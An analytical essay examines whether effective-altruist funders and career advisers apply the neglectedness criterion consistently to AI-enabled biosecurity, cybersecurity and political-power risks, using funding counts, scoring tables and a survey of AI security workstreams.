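# Consistency of neglectedness judgments across biosecurity, cybersecurity and political power

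## What neglectedness measures and what it means to apply it consistently

Neglectedness measures how few resources already go to a problem. Donors, researchers and people choosing careers use it to compare problems because they expect the first people to work on a problem to take the easiest opportunities and leave harder ones for later arrivals. They usually consider it alongside the size of the problem and how easy it is to make progress on it, in the importance, tractability, neglectedness framework. This framework is a standard tool in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many people who fund or study AI risks come from that movement.

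AI safety funders and researchers took up AI-enabled bioweapons and cyber risk even though biosecurity and cybersecurity were already large fields. Some in the same community face a charge of inconsistency for giving work on political power lower priority, partly on the grounds that political scientists and others already study it. That work includes the study of AI-enabled power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain very great and unchecked power over everyone else.

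Most of the written judgments come from two organisations, 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation that publishes ranked profiles of world problems, scored partly on neglectedness. Its introductory guide, *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, tells readers to look for large problems that few people already work on. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large philanthropic funder. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, Coefficient Giving created the framework, and 80,000 Hours then developed it with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at the University of Oxford.

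### The three factors and the 1/R result

The aim is to estimate how much good an extra dollar (or an extra person) does when it goes to a given problem. That is hard to judge directly, so 80,000 Hours splits it into three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio is the scale of the problem. The second is its solvability, which 80,000 Hours estimates by judging what fraction of the remaining problem would go away if direct effort doubled. The third is neglectedness, the fraction by which one more dollar raises total spending on the problem. If R dollars a year already go to the problem, that fraction is 1/R, as the forum user sbehmer wrote in *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* (2018).

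This is arithmetic and holds whatever the returns to effort are. But a small R means that an extra dollar does more good only if the solvability term stays roughly the same as R grows, as it does when returns are logarithmic. Suppose the benefits from a field are B = k ln R, where k represents the scale and solvability of the problem. Each doubling of resources then adds the same benefit, k ln 2, and the value of an extra dollar is the slope of the curve, k/R.

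If two problems have the same k, but the first receives $10 million a year and the second $1 billion, an extra dollar does 100 times as much good in the first. A $1 million grant does about 95 times as much, because it is large enough to move the first problem some way along its curve. 80,000 Hours' scoring table gives the same hundredfold gap, since the first problem gets 8 points for neglectedness, the second gets 4, and every two points stand for a factor of ten. If benefits instead grow with the square root of R, the extra dollar does only ten times as much good in the first problem, and if they grow in proportion to R, it does the same good in both.

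The case for the logarithmic curve is reasonable but incomplete. Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas made up of many different problems, such as a research field. One of his examples is drug development, where the number of new approvals in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while spending has grown exponentially, as a logarithmic curve predicts (though he grants that running out of easy discoveries may not be the only cause). He expects returns to be higher than logarithmic early in a field's life and lower late in it. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that counted first-rate contributors and found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields and square-root behaviour in young ones. Work on how AI changes an older risk is young, so the disputed judgments use 1/R where it is least dependable.

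Neglectedness is also a weaker guide when other funders know things that a newcomer doesn't. In sbehmer's model, each cause has some importance and tractability that a newcomer can see and some that the newcomer cannot. If earlier funders gave at random, R would be a good guide to marginal value. If they acted partly on things the newcomer has missed, the well-funded causes will tend to be better, which weakens the link between a small R and a large marginal value. At the extreme, where all funders share the same values and information, they move money until an extra dollar does equal good in every cause they support, and R no longer helps the newcomer choose among those causes. 80,000 Hours concedes something similar when it calls neglectedness a good proxy only where others stay away for bad reasons. A large existing field may therefore mean that the easy work is done, or that informed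 people found the problem worth their money, and either could be true of virology, network security and political science.

### What goes into R

R depends on how the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow definitions tend to score better than broad ones, so "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", and that a motivated person could exploit this. For a risk that AI changes, the two obvious definitions differ widely in scope. A field-wide count includes all the spending or people in an established field, such as biosecurity or political science. An AI-specific count includes only work aimed at the risk as AI changes it.

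Neither the field-wide count nor the AI-specific count quite measures how much of the easy work is done, because only some of the older work helps with the new risk. 80,000 Hours separates direct effort, by groups consciously working on a problem, from indirect effort, by people working on something adjacent. It gives the example of ageing. Few people study the causes of ageing directly, yet 80,000 Hours thinks most progress against it probably comes from ordinary biomedical research. Indirect effort can be included by using a relevance weight, w, which is the fraction of the field's existing work assumed to help with the specific risk. If D is the AI-specific spending and I is the rest of the field's spending, the resources that matter are R = D + wI. The field-wide count sets w to 1, and the AI-specific count sets it to 0.

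The choice of w can outweigh everything else in the score. Imagine a field that spends a billion dollars a year, ten million of it on the AI-specific risk:

| Count | Relevance weight | R | Neglectedness score | Value of an extra dollar, relative to the field-wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field-wide | 1 | $1 billion | 4 | 1 |
| Weighted | 0.5 | $505 million | 4.6 | 2 |
| Weighted | 0.05 | $59.5 million | 6.5 | 17 |
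| AI-specific | 0 | $10 million | 8 | 100 |

When two problems' total scores differ by four points, 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that the higher-scoring one is the better choice. It considers a gap of three or less a close call. Here, the counting rule alone accounts for a four-point difference.

In practice 80,000 Hours usually scores only direct effort and corrects for the rest under solvability. With logarithmic returns to D + wI, counting only D makes the neglectedness term 1/D, but doubling D raises the relevant total by a smaller proportion, so the solvability term is multiplied by D/(D + wI). The product of the two is 1/(D + wI), the same as if the weighted indirect effort had been counted under neglectedness. In the row with a weight of 0.05, solvability would have to drop to about a sixth of its uncorrected value. An author who reports an AI-specific count has therefore not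 necessarily ignored the older field, and a reader has to check the solvability score to find out. Conversely, an author who uses a field-wide count for politics and then lowers solvability because so many able people have already tried has counted the same scholars twice.

The boundary also has to match the one used for scale. Lizka's forum post *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), on back-of-the-envelope calculations with the framework, describes how estimates go wrong when people judge importance by a broad mission and neglectedness by a narrow kind of work. Her example is "improving institutional decision-making". Saner institutions would be worth a great deal, but counting only the people who describe their job with that phrase leaves out everyone else whose work makes institutions saner. An advocate of work on AI-enabled power concentration makes this mistake by taking the whole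 danger of tyranny as the scale but counting only a few dozen specialists. A sceptic makes the reverse mistake by considering only the danger that AI adds but counting every living political scientist. Lizka asks for consistency rather than any particular boundary ("The point is consistency"). She advises treating a neglected part of a crowded field as its own problem when judging both importance and neglectedness.

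Neglectedness also depends on whose resources are counted. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) prefers causes that receive less attention from others, "including donors, businesses, and governments". An older page, *Cause Selection*, had the phrase "particularly other major philanthropists" instead. A field with large government budgets and few foundations looks crowded under the newer wording but may look neglected under the older one. Counting money can also give a different result from counting people, since a field may have thousands of salaried academics but very little grant money for a particular question. In such cases, 80,000 Hours' rule is to use the column of its table that gives the lower score, because that is where most of the resources are.

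### Objections to the criterion

Some critics think neglectedness is measured with the wrong unit. Linsefors (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, proposed counting the resources that go to a particular solution rather than to a whole problem. She points out that 80,000 Hours' own example of a crowded area, mass immunisation of children, is a solution to the problem of disease. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small part of that pays for ways of feeding people without sunlight if prevention fails. A commenter on her post suggested that effective altruists avoid politics partly because they misuse neglectedness, since politics as an area is crowded but probably holds many neglected interventions.

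The best reply in that discussion is that a cause is only a cluster of solutions, which one can define at any level, from international development down to malaria nets in a single village. Narrow clusters allow better targeting but are poor guides for a career, because the most effective solution changes over the years. Another commenter, who works in biotechnology, added that a neglected solution within a busy field may be neglected for a reason, and described a start-up that has almost no competitors if one defines its market by its unusual molecules but many if one defines it by what the product does. People can also be wrong about which solutions are neglected. Linsefors named rainforest protection as a neglected answer to climate change, but a reader objected that natural solutions are among the best-funded parts of climate philanthropy. Judging neglectedness solution by solution is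 legitimate, but it requires closer knowledge of a field than outsiders tend to have. It also doesn't favor any one field, since biosecurity, cybersecurity and politics all contain areas where few people work.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the same forum, criticizes the formula itself. It argues that the middle terms add nothing, because they cancel to leave "good done per extra dollar". If nobody has worked on a problem, the formula divides by zero. The percentage by which a donor increases resources also depends on what other people gave earlier. Adding $100 to $100,000 is a 0.1% increase, while adding $200 to $1 million is only a 0.02% increase. The essay also argues that returns diminish more slowly for problems where there is more to do, such as building a robust system of global governance, than for narrower ones, such as eliminating one parasitic disease. Work on some problems,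 such as developing a vaccine, achieves almost nothing until the last piece is in place, so it does not fit the usual pattern of easy gains followed by harder ones.

Much of this criticism has an answer. The terms cancel by design, because the split replaces one quantity that nobody can estimate with three that people can at least discuss. 80,000 Hours told the essay's writer that earlier contributions appear in solvability because it is an elasticity, a ratio of percentage changes. For all-or-nothing problems, Cotton-Barratt had argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefits still grow roughly with the logarithm of effort. If the effort needed could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of solving the problem.

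The point about speed still holds, however. If political institutions are a much larger problem than critics assume, a large existing literature may cover only a small share of the useful work. The essay also notes that 80,000 Hours' profiles at the time counted existing spending against climate change, nuclear security and biosecurity, so the charge of inconsistency cannot be that nobody ever did this for biosecurity.

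A third criticism is that a problem can have too few people working on it. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, had studied baitfish, fish stocking and rodents fed to pet snakes, which almost nobody was working on, and came to see this neglect as partly a disadvantage. Whoever starts has to build knowledge from nothing, staff an organisation with beginners and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of, whereas a donor who likes suicide hotlines can fund one right away. Commenters replied that low solvability already covers such start-up costs. Šimčikas agreed that this is true of the formula, but said that the formula breaks down for an entirely new cause and that people mostly use the framework informally, without making that correction. A more useful suggestion was to judge the cause at the scale of the planned investment, because a small grant may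 be used up by start-up costs while a large one gets past them. Šimčikas also allows that what a funder learns by trying can outweigh the cost.

Coefficient Giving reports the opposite experience, that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far. Its example is lead poisoning, which drew about $10–15 million a year from philanthropy before the organisation launched a fund in 2024 that spent $42 million in its first year. But researchers already knew a good deal about lead, and effective measures existed. An established related field makes a new programme easier to start, because the programme can hire and learn from the same scholars who are counted as competition in a neglectedness score.

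### A definition of consistency

Neglectedness judgments are consistent if their author uses the same counting rule for every field, or states a difference between the fields that justifies a different rule. The rule covers the boundary of the problem, whose resources count, whether to count money or people, and how to estimate the relevance weight. The weights themselves can differ. For example, an author could consistently estimate that a tenth of biosecurity work helps against AI-enabled bioweapons and that half of political science helps against AI-enabled power concentration, as long as the same kind of evidence supports both estimates.

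A reason for applying the neglectedness criterion differently across these fields has to identify a difference between them. The fact that scholars already study political power is not enough, because epidemiologists already study outbreaks and security engineers already study intrusions. There would be a difference if most of the existing scholarship on political power carried over to the AI case and most of the existing biology did not. Without such a difference, an author who applies the criterion to one option but not to another that it fits equally well is using it selectively.

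A funder can reach different verdicts on two risks and still be consistent. Suppose $10 million a year goes to one risk and $200 million to another, counting only AI-specific spending. Their neglectedness scores are 8 and about 5.4, and a funder who supports work on the first but not the second is applying a single rule. A funder may also enter the more crowded field because the problem there is larger. Coefficient Giving says that a cause does not have to be neglected, that it can find good openings in crowded areas when the stakes are high enough, and that it has come to put significantly more weight on importance over the past decade. This policy permits work in a field as large as biosecurity. A funder would be applying it selectively only if it believed the stakes in politics were comparable but refused to look for good openings there.

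Consistency also depends on who made the judgments and when. If 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving count the work in a field differently, they disagree, but neither has contradicted itself. An organisation that revised its criteria between assessing two fields may have treated them differently without favouring either. Equal scores can also hide inconsistent counting, as when an author counts all the work in one field but only the AI-specific work in the other.

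## Biosecurity: a field with billions in public money that funders entered

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent or contain natural pandemics, bioterrorism, biological weapons and accidents in research on dangerous pathogens. Governments already spent billions of dollars a year on it when Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was first looking for causes. Open Philanthropy's staff publicly acknowledged this, and the organization entered the field in 2015 anyway. Funders and researchers have given two arguments for calling biosecurity neglected despite this spending. The first is that few philanthropists worked on it. The second, which became prominent later, is that the field paid little attention to the most extreme events.

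### From the 2012 figure to the first grant

GiveWell, the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began, published *Biosecurity* in January 2014. It was a "shallow" investigation, meaning that staff worked on it for a fixed time. They read some documents and talked to four people, from the Skoll Global Threats Fund, the Sloan Foundation and two university research centres. All four worked in the field or funded it, so they had professional reasons to think it deserved more money.

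The US federal government spent $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, according to a figure GiveWell took from researchers at the UPMC Center for Health Security. About $1.3 billion of it went to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a similar amount to the National Institutes of Health. Less than 10% went to programmes that dealt only with biosecurity, and the rest went to programmes that also had other aims, such as general disaster preparedness. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity* puts spending on the biosecurity-only programmes at $478.3 million, though the copy on the funder's current website carries a warning that some of the content may be out of date.

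Foundations spent far less than the government. Sloan put $44 million into biosecurity between 2000 and 2010 and then closed its programme. Skoll was the only foundation GiveWell knew of that still had a dedicated programme, and it seems to have spent about $1.5 million in 2011. On 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale, the government's $5.6 billion a year scores about 2.5 and Skoll's $1.5 million scores about 9.6, so counting only Skoll's money instead of the government's raises the score by about seven points.

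GiveWell did not yet recommend entering the field. Because governments were already so involved, it expected a new philanthropist to mostly do advocacy, for example for better disease surveillance or stricter oversight of risky research. It thought useful gaps probably existed, because the Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center had given the United States an F on five of seven measures of readiness for a global biological crisis in a 2011 report. But GiveWell said it did not know what anyone should do about them and had seen no systematic estimate of how large the risks were.

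In June 2014, Alexander Berger compared biosecurity with other threats to civilisation in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. One of his three criteria was "crowdedness", the reverse of neglectedness. He ranked biosecurity first, ahead of geoengineering research and AI, and noted that it received about $5 billion from the US government but little from foundations. He thought the distinction between government and foundation money was at least potentially meaningful, because governments and philanthropists have different incentives and constraints, and a philanthropist might influence a much larger amount of government spending.

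Berger also judged the other risks he discussed by their philanthropic funding, so he did not devise this measure to justify including biosecurity. He considered nuclear security more crowded than biosecurity because foundations gave it tens of millions of dollars a year, and climate change more crowded still because they gave it hundreds of millions. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions from philanthropy.

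By about March 2015 biosecurity was the top priority. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* gave several reasons, and neglectedness was only one of them. Staff saw biosecurity as the most threatening risk on their list, with the possible exception of AI. They believed that there were opportunities to improve preparedness, and that some of the same measures would help against both natural outbreaks and engineered ones. The field was also complicated enough to justify hiring a specialist. Finally, staff argued that large government budgets combined with little philanthropy gave them a chance to "leverage public money".

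In the same update, GiveWell's staff wrote that they were now unsure how to think about the crowdedness of research on AI risks, to which Elon Musk had just committed $10 million. Several hundred times as much government money had not deterred them from biosecurity. They could have reacted this way if they were counting philanthropic money, but not if they counted every dollar alike.

The first grant was only $300,000. Good Ventures, the foundation that had created Open Philanthropy together with GiveWell, offered in mid-February 2015 to cover the remaining needs of the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former senators and officials who were reviewing American policy. According to Open Philanthropy, the panel needed about $570,000 in total, had raised only about $125,000 by early February, and had postponed a meeting for lack of money. The panel's shortfall is better evidence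 of neglect than any count of the field. A panel led by Joe Lieberman and Tom Ridge could not raise half a million dollars in a field that received billions, which suggests that little of that money was available for setting priorities.

### Whether government money should count

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that the scarcity of philanthropists is weak evidence of how much good the next dollar will do. Virologists take the easiest opportunities whether their grants come from the government or a foundation, so R has to include the $5.6 billion, and one more donor raises R by only a tiny fraction. Governments also spend heavily in most fields where foundations are scarce, so a funder who counts only philanthropy can find neglect almost anywhere.

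Berger's point about influence is the best reply. Suppose that $1 million of advocacy persuades a government to move 1% of a $5.6 billion budget to uses that do twice as much good per dollar. In one year, the gain is worth $56 million of ordinary spending. If the budget were only $56 million, the same 1% shift would gain $560,000, which is less than the advocacy cost. On this argument, a larger public budget lets a philanthropist do more good per dollar. The donor competes only with existing efforts to improve how the government spends, and in 2015 there seemed to be few of them.

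The reply depends on the advocacy working, and larger budgets may be harder to change because more agencies and contractors defend them. Open Philanthropy acknowledged a strong possibility that nobody would act on the panel's recommendations, and it knew that a similar effort, the 2011 report with the F grades, seemed to have changed little. Leverage was thus a plausible hypothesis when the funder entered the field, and it intended to test that hypothesis by making grants. The leverage argument is also as much about tractability as neglectedness, and it could be made about any other field where governments spend heavily and badly.

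It has also become harder to show that few philanthropists fund biosecurity. A rough count from about early 2024, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, put biosecurity philanthropy at around $1 billion a year, with a range of $780 million to $1.6 billion. The Wellcome Trust accounted for about $370 million and the Gates Foundation for about $330 million. The contrast with 2014 is partly due to definitions, because this count included vaccine development, research on how diseases work and antibiotic resistance, while GiveWell had looked for programmes dedicated to biosecurity. After the Covid-19 pandemic, Open Philanthropy's programme page, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, still described philanthropic support as relatively small. That description fits the narrow definition much better than the broad one, and the argument for the narrow definition is that most of the money does not address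 the worst risks.

### A field that neglects its own extreme cases

This second argument is that the field is large, but most of its money goes to the wrong part of the problem. Parts of the argument appear in the early documents. Berger had argued that governments underinvest in preventing global catastrophes because many of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot vote. In its account of the Blue Ribbon grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it probably cared more than the panel did about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and less about agents such as anthrax. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so even a large attack would mostly have local effects.

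Jaime Yassif's *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2017) defined the idea more clearly. Yassif worked for Open Philanthropy but wrote in her own name. She focused on pandemics that could kill more than a hundred million people and could worsen as one system after another failed. She thought engineered pathogens might be more likely than natural ones to cause an event of that size, and she called for practical work on diagnostic tools and on antivirals that act against many viruses.

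In the same year Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, compared the value of preventing human extinction with that of existing biosecurity work. Their models put the chance of extinction from biological causes between 0.00016% and 0.014% a century. They then assumed that a $250 billion programme would cut this risk by 1%. Once they counted all the people who might live in the future, the programme cost between $0.13 and $1,600 for each year of healthy life, less than rich countries pay to gain such a year through extra health care. The result depends on the size of the stakes, since they did not derive the 1% reduction from particular projects. It gives a reason to care about extreme events even in a crowded field, but it does not show that the field neglects them.

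The most careful judgment of biosecurity's neglectedness is in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a profile Gregory Lewis wrote in 2020 while he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Lewis sets the threshold for a global catastrophic biological risk at roughly the death of a tenth of humanity. This excludes antibiotic resistance, although in a worst-case model it kills 100 million people over 35 years. He calls global catastrophic biological risks "somewhat neglected". Current spending is in the billions, but a "guesstimated" adjustment for quality reduces that to about $1 billion a year.

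That adjustment amounts to a relevance weight. The US government alone planned to spend around $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, so if the whole world spent at least that much, Lewis's $1 billion implies a weight of a third or less. A billion dollars scores 4 for neglectedness on 80,000 Hours' scale, which is not high. Lewis pointed out that even if only a small fraction of the biosecurity budget was relevant, it would look much larger than the tens of millions a year then spent on AI safety. 80,000 Hours still listed biosecurity among the world's most pressing problems.

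Lewis gives good reasons for counting part of the older work. Governments also want to avoid events that would kill hundreds of millions of people, even if they care little about the distant future. Many measures, such as surveillance systems, also help against both small and large outbreaks. In his view, most existing projects roughly serve the goal of preventing the worst cases, but few target it directly. A donor could "buy the index" by adding money to the field as it is, but Lewis would rather complement it with work that is especially useful against the worst cases. He prefers this to starting something separate from the biosecurity community, because he thinks the existing effort is worth steering.

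His examples make the misallocation easier to believe. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had about three full-time staff and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant, and its members had to end their 2018 meeting a day early for lack of funds. By contrast, efforts to develop and stockpile anthrax vaccines had cost billions. The comparison does not show that the treaty could have used more money well, because it also has no way to verify compliance and a single state can block its decisions.

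Elsewhere, Lewis shifts the meaning of neglect. He takes high returns on further spending as a clue that biosecurity is neglected in absolute terms, and cites a World Bank estimate that investing $1.9–3.4 billion in joint human and animal health would cut the likelihood of pandemics by 20% and return 14–49% (he thinks this is optimistic). But neglectedness was supposed to help people predict returns they could not observe. If they can already estimate the returns, counting resources adds little, and any crowded field with good opportunities left would qualify as neglected. He also says that biosecurity is relatively more neglected than AI among people whose main concern is the long-term future. That counts people by their values and leaves out most of those who do the work.

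Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, later extended the argument. Christian Ruhl's guide for the organisation, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, used interviews and funding data to conclude that governments and traditional philanthropists spend billions on health security but disproportionately neglect the most dangerous threats, even after Covid-19. The guide's announcement, *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks*, therefore urged private donors to fill the gap with measures that would work against many different pathogens, and recommended SecureBio and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* records a $3 million grant to help launch IBBIS.

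The interviews included people who had run policy in government, and one former senior official said that work in this area would not get funded without philanthropists. Such people know where budgets go, though some also lead institutions that would gain from larger budgets. The four publications behind this second argument come from one circle, so they support it less than four separate groups reaching the same view would. Yassif worked at Open Philanthropy, Snyder-Beattie later did, and both commented on Lewis's profile. Snyder-Beattie also reviewed Ruhl's guide, and Ruhl has since joined Open Philanthropy. A small specialism will always have such overlaps, and they do not make the publications wrong.

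How much ordinary biosecurity work helps in an extreme case remains in dispute. Vaccine research, hospitals and surveillance would all help somewhat against an engineered pandemic, but much less if the pathogen spread and killed faster than a vaccine could arrive. Prevention and protective equipment matter more in that case. Nobody has measured the relevance weight, and a third and a twentieth are both reasonable guesses. The argument from extreme cases cannot support favouring biosecurity until someone establishes whether political science similarly neglects the worst outcomes.

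### How AI entered the picture

For most of this period, funders treated AI and biology as separate problems. Berger listed them as rival candidates in 2014, and Lewis compared them in 2020 as the two leading concerns of people who focus on the long-term future. He judged AI the larger danger but advised people with suitable skills to explore biology first. He mentioned that governing the two technologies raised similar problems, but he based his argument that risk was growing on developments in biotechnology itself, such as the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox.

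By the time of Ruhl's guide, whose interviews date from 2023, Founders Pledge listed AI among the technologies that were changing the threat and putting powerful tools into many more hands. This was a reason to think the risk was growing. The guide's case for neglect concerned something else, the failure of existing budgets to target extreme pandemics, and it would have read much the same without AI. AI-enabled biological risk thus came into a cause that funders had already judged neglected, and it inherited the verdict. (An existing programme may itself have made the addition easier.)

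Research institutes took up the subject with some of the same money. The RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, were both working on AI and biology by early 2024. The person who counted biosecurity philanthropy for Open Philanthropy had trouble finding any work explicitly on the combination that lacked funding from effective altruists, usually Open Philanthropy. The subject may have been neglected, or other funders may have treated it as part of ordinary biosecurity or AI safety without labeling it separately.

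AI developers had a different reason to act. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which both first appeared in 2023, treat help with biological weapons as a danger that can require stronger safeguards. Their reasoning is based on what a model might enable someone to do, not on the size of the biosecurity field. A company is responsible for the harm its own product could cause however many other people work on the problem, much as a chemical plant has to control its own emissions whether or not environmental charities are well funded. The charge of inconsistency therefore applies to funders and career advisers who rank causes by neglectedness, and hardly at all to a developer that tests its models for this danger.

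### Estimates of the AI-specific work

The best available figure for spending on AI and biology specifically comes from the same early-2024 count. Its compiler guessed that philanthropic work explicitly labelled as tackling AI misuse in biology received roughly $1–10 million a year, and possibly a fair bit less. The guess leaves out government funding, developers' own spending on tests and safeguards, and biological work that donors record under AI safety. The true total was therefore higher even then, and the figure is now more than two years old in a fast-moving field.

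Comparing this estimate with the compiler's others shows how much the total falls as the field is defined more narrowly. The scores come from applying 80,000 Hours' scale to each amount.

| What the count includes | Dollars a year | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|
| All biosecurity, public and private | about $130 billion | about 0 |
| US government biosecurity (2023) | $24.3 billion | 1.2 |
| Biosecurity philanthropy | about $1 billion | 4 |
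| Philanthropy aimed at global catastrophic biological risks | about $40 million | 6.8 |
| Philanthropy aimed explicitly at AI and biology | $1–10 million | 8 to 10 |

These figures are rough. Compiling them took no more than 40 hours, and a reader soon found that the compiler had mistaken a five-year budget request for a single year's spending. That error had made the American share of government money look like 90% when it was closer to a quarter. The compiler was about 70% confident that the figures were right to within a factor of two or three for a given definition of biosecurity, and allowed for a factor of five when the definition was also in doubt. However, a fivefold error changes a score by only 1.4 points, while the choice of row changes it by as much as ten.

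The bottom row is the hardest to defend as a measure of neglect. AI might help an attacker design or produce a pathogen, but the attacker would still have to obtain genetic material and release the pathogen. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA can stop a dangerous order whether or not AI was involved, and masks and early detection also work the same way in both cases. Most of the $40 million for catastrophic biological risks therefore probably helps against AI-enabled risks too. If all of it does, AI-enabled biological risk scores about 7 instead of 8 to 10, and counting any useful part of the government's billions would lower the score further.

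Open Philanthropy's grants database showed $191 million for biosecurity by February 2024, and the funder later reported making more than 120 grants and giving more than $200 million. The $191 million averages about $21 million a year over the nine years from 2015, less than a thousandth of what the US government spent on biosecurity in 2023. One reader of the 2024 count asked why Open Philanthropy still wanted to know how crowded the field was, when neglectedness is mainly useful for finding promising areas at the start. The reader argued that after nine years of grants, it should have been measuring what its latest grants achieved.

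## Cybersecurity: a large industry and the parts of it called neglected

Cybersecurity, or information security, aims to stop people from reading, altering or disabling computer systems and data without permission. Companies, governments and other organisations pay for it mainly to protect themselves. The research firm Gartner (2025) expected customers worldwide to spend $213 billion on it in 2025. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner's forecast of 24 September 2026 put spending for 2026 at $247.5 billion. That amount is nearly twice the rough total for all biosecurity, and extending 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale to it gives a score slightly below zero. Staff at Open Philanthropy still encouraged people to enter the field, and 80,000 Hours later did too.

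### The case for security careers

In June 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser, two Open Philanthropy staff members writing in their own names, made the case in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). They expected states and other capable attackers to try harder to steal the work of leading AI projects as AI improved. A thief might then be the first to deploy very powerful AI, and might do so recklessly. Theft could also intensify races between projects and leave less time for safety research. In biosecurity, the work of Open Philanthropy and its grantees was already hampered by the worry that research on preventing attacks could help an attacker who got hold of it.

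These arguments concern the importance of security and would hold however many people worked on it. The evidence of neglect came from Open Philanthropy's attempt to hire a full-time security expert to help its grantees. It began looking in February 2018 and had found nobody sixteen months later. Senior people in the field described a seller's market. Strong candidates could run large teams at big technology companies for six- to seven-figure pay. Open Philanthropy's job had less prestige and did not match any standard job title. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected the grantees to have the same trouble hiring. They thought that people who already cared about catastrophic risk would mind these drawbacks less, and might also concentrate more on resisting state attackers.

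Some of the obstacles to hiring came from Open Philanthropy itself. It knew too little about security to judge candidates easily, was wary of giving a new person access to sensitive information, and feared that grantees would feel obliged to work with whomever it hired. A large AI company hiring for its own security team would have fewer of these problems. Higher pay can also partly overcome a seller's market, and Open Philanthropy had a lot of money.

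Still, the failed search suggests that a bigger industry trains more people who could do the work but also makes them harder to recruit, an effect that a count of resources doesn't show. Security professionals had skills that would have transferred well to AI companies and biology labs, but other employers had already hired them and bid up their pay.

There were also few openings. Zabel and Muehlhauser put demand at about 3 to 15 people, mostly in AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would pass 25 within ten years, and at least plausible that it would pass 75. They suggested training at a company such as Google or in government, and noted that people who couldn't find a job reducing catastrophic risk would still have a well-paid career. One reader replied that the post had prompted them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

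80,000 Hours made information security a priority career path in April 2023. It wrote in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* that the skills would help with problems that are "extremely important, neglected, and tractable", by which it meant pandemics and AI-related catastrophe. 80,000 Hours was therefore calling those problems neglected, rather than security itself, and it did not count the people or money already in security.

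80,000 Hours called information security "a relatively niche field", which is hard to reconcile with the size of the industry unless it meant that few people choose the field for altruistic reasons. It also cited an official projection that the number of information security analysts in the United States would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. Growth that fast would normally count against neglectedness, but it used the projection as evidence that the skills would stay in demand.

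Its evidence of scarcity resembled Open Philanthropy's. People at key organisations, particularly AI companies, often told 80,000 Hours that security roles were very important but hard to fill, and many of these organisations wanted staff who cared about reducing catastrophic risk. The two recommendations were not independent, because Zabel and Muehlhauser had discussed their reasoning with 80,000 Hours in 2019. But the AI companies' reports are additional evidence, which makes it less likely that the first search failed only because of Open Philanthropy's unusual position.

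Both recommendations treated the industry's size as a benefit to the person entering it, who could get good training and a well-paid fallback. This makes sense in career advice, because the individual bears the risk of not finding the intended job, but it doesn't help in judging how much good one more security worker does.

### Chaver's count

Several years later, Abbey Chaver published the first detailed count of the relevant work, *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, which compares the resources going to different kinds of AI-related security work. Chaver is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and she published the survey between then and mid-February 2026. She describes it as relatively shallow and says it should not be seen as an official position of the funder.

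Chaver listed organisations and estimated how many people at each contributed to relevant projects. She excluded work that relies on heavy machine-learning research, such as interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models. Her estimates were:

| Group | Workstream | Estimated contributors | On her shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing AI from human attackers | Preventing theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and algorithms | 30–40 | Yes |
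| | Preventing tampering with models | 30–50 | Yes |
| | Controlling who can use models, to prevent misuse | 2–10 | Yes |
| | Verifying what large computing facilities are used for | 20–30 | Yes |
| | Red-teaming (attacking AI systems to find their flaws) | 200 | No |
| Securing systems from rogue AI | Using untrusted AI workers safely | 5–15 | Yes |
| | Preventing and responding to AI that runs without oversight | 1–5 | Yes |
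| Responding to AI's cyber capabilities | Evaluating models' hacking abilities | 70–80 | No |
| | Tracking AI-enabled attacks | 5–10 | No |
| | Securing critical infrastructure | 150–200 | No |
| | Securing code written by AI | 120–150 | No |
| | Epistemic security, such as watermarks for AI-generated material | 150–200 | No |

Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced the shortlisted areas with regard to existential risk, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time. The average contributor therefore spends a third to half of a full-time job on them. The ranges for the six shortlisted rows add up to 88–150 people, and the ranges for the other six add up to about 700–840. The shortlist covers roughly a seventh of the contributors in the table, though some people may appear in more than one row.

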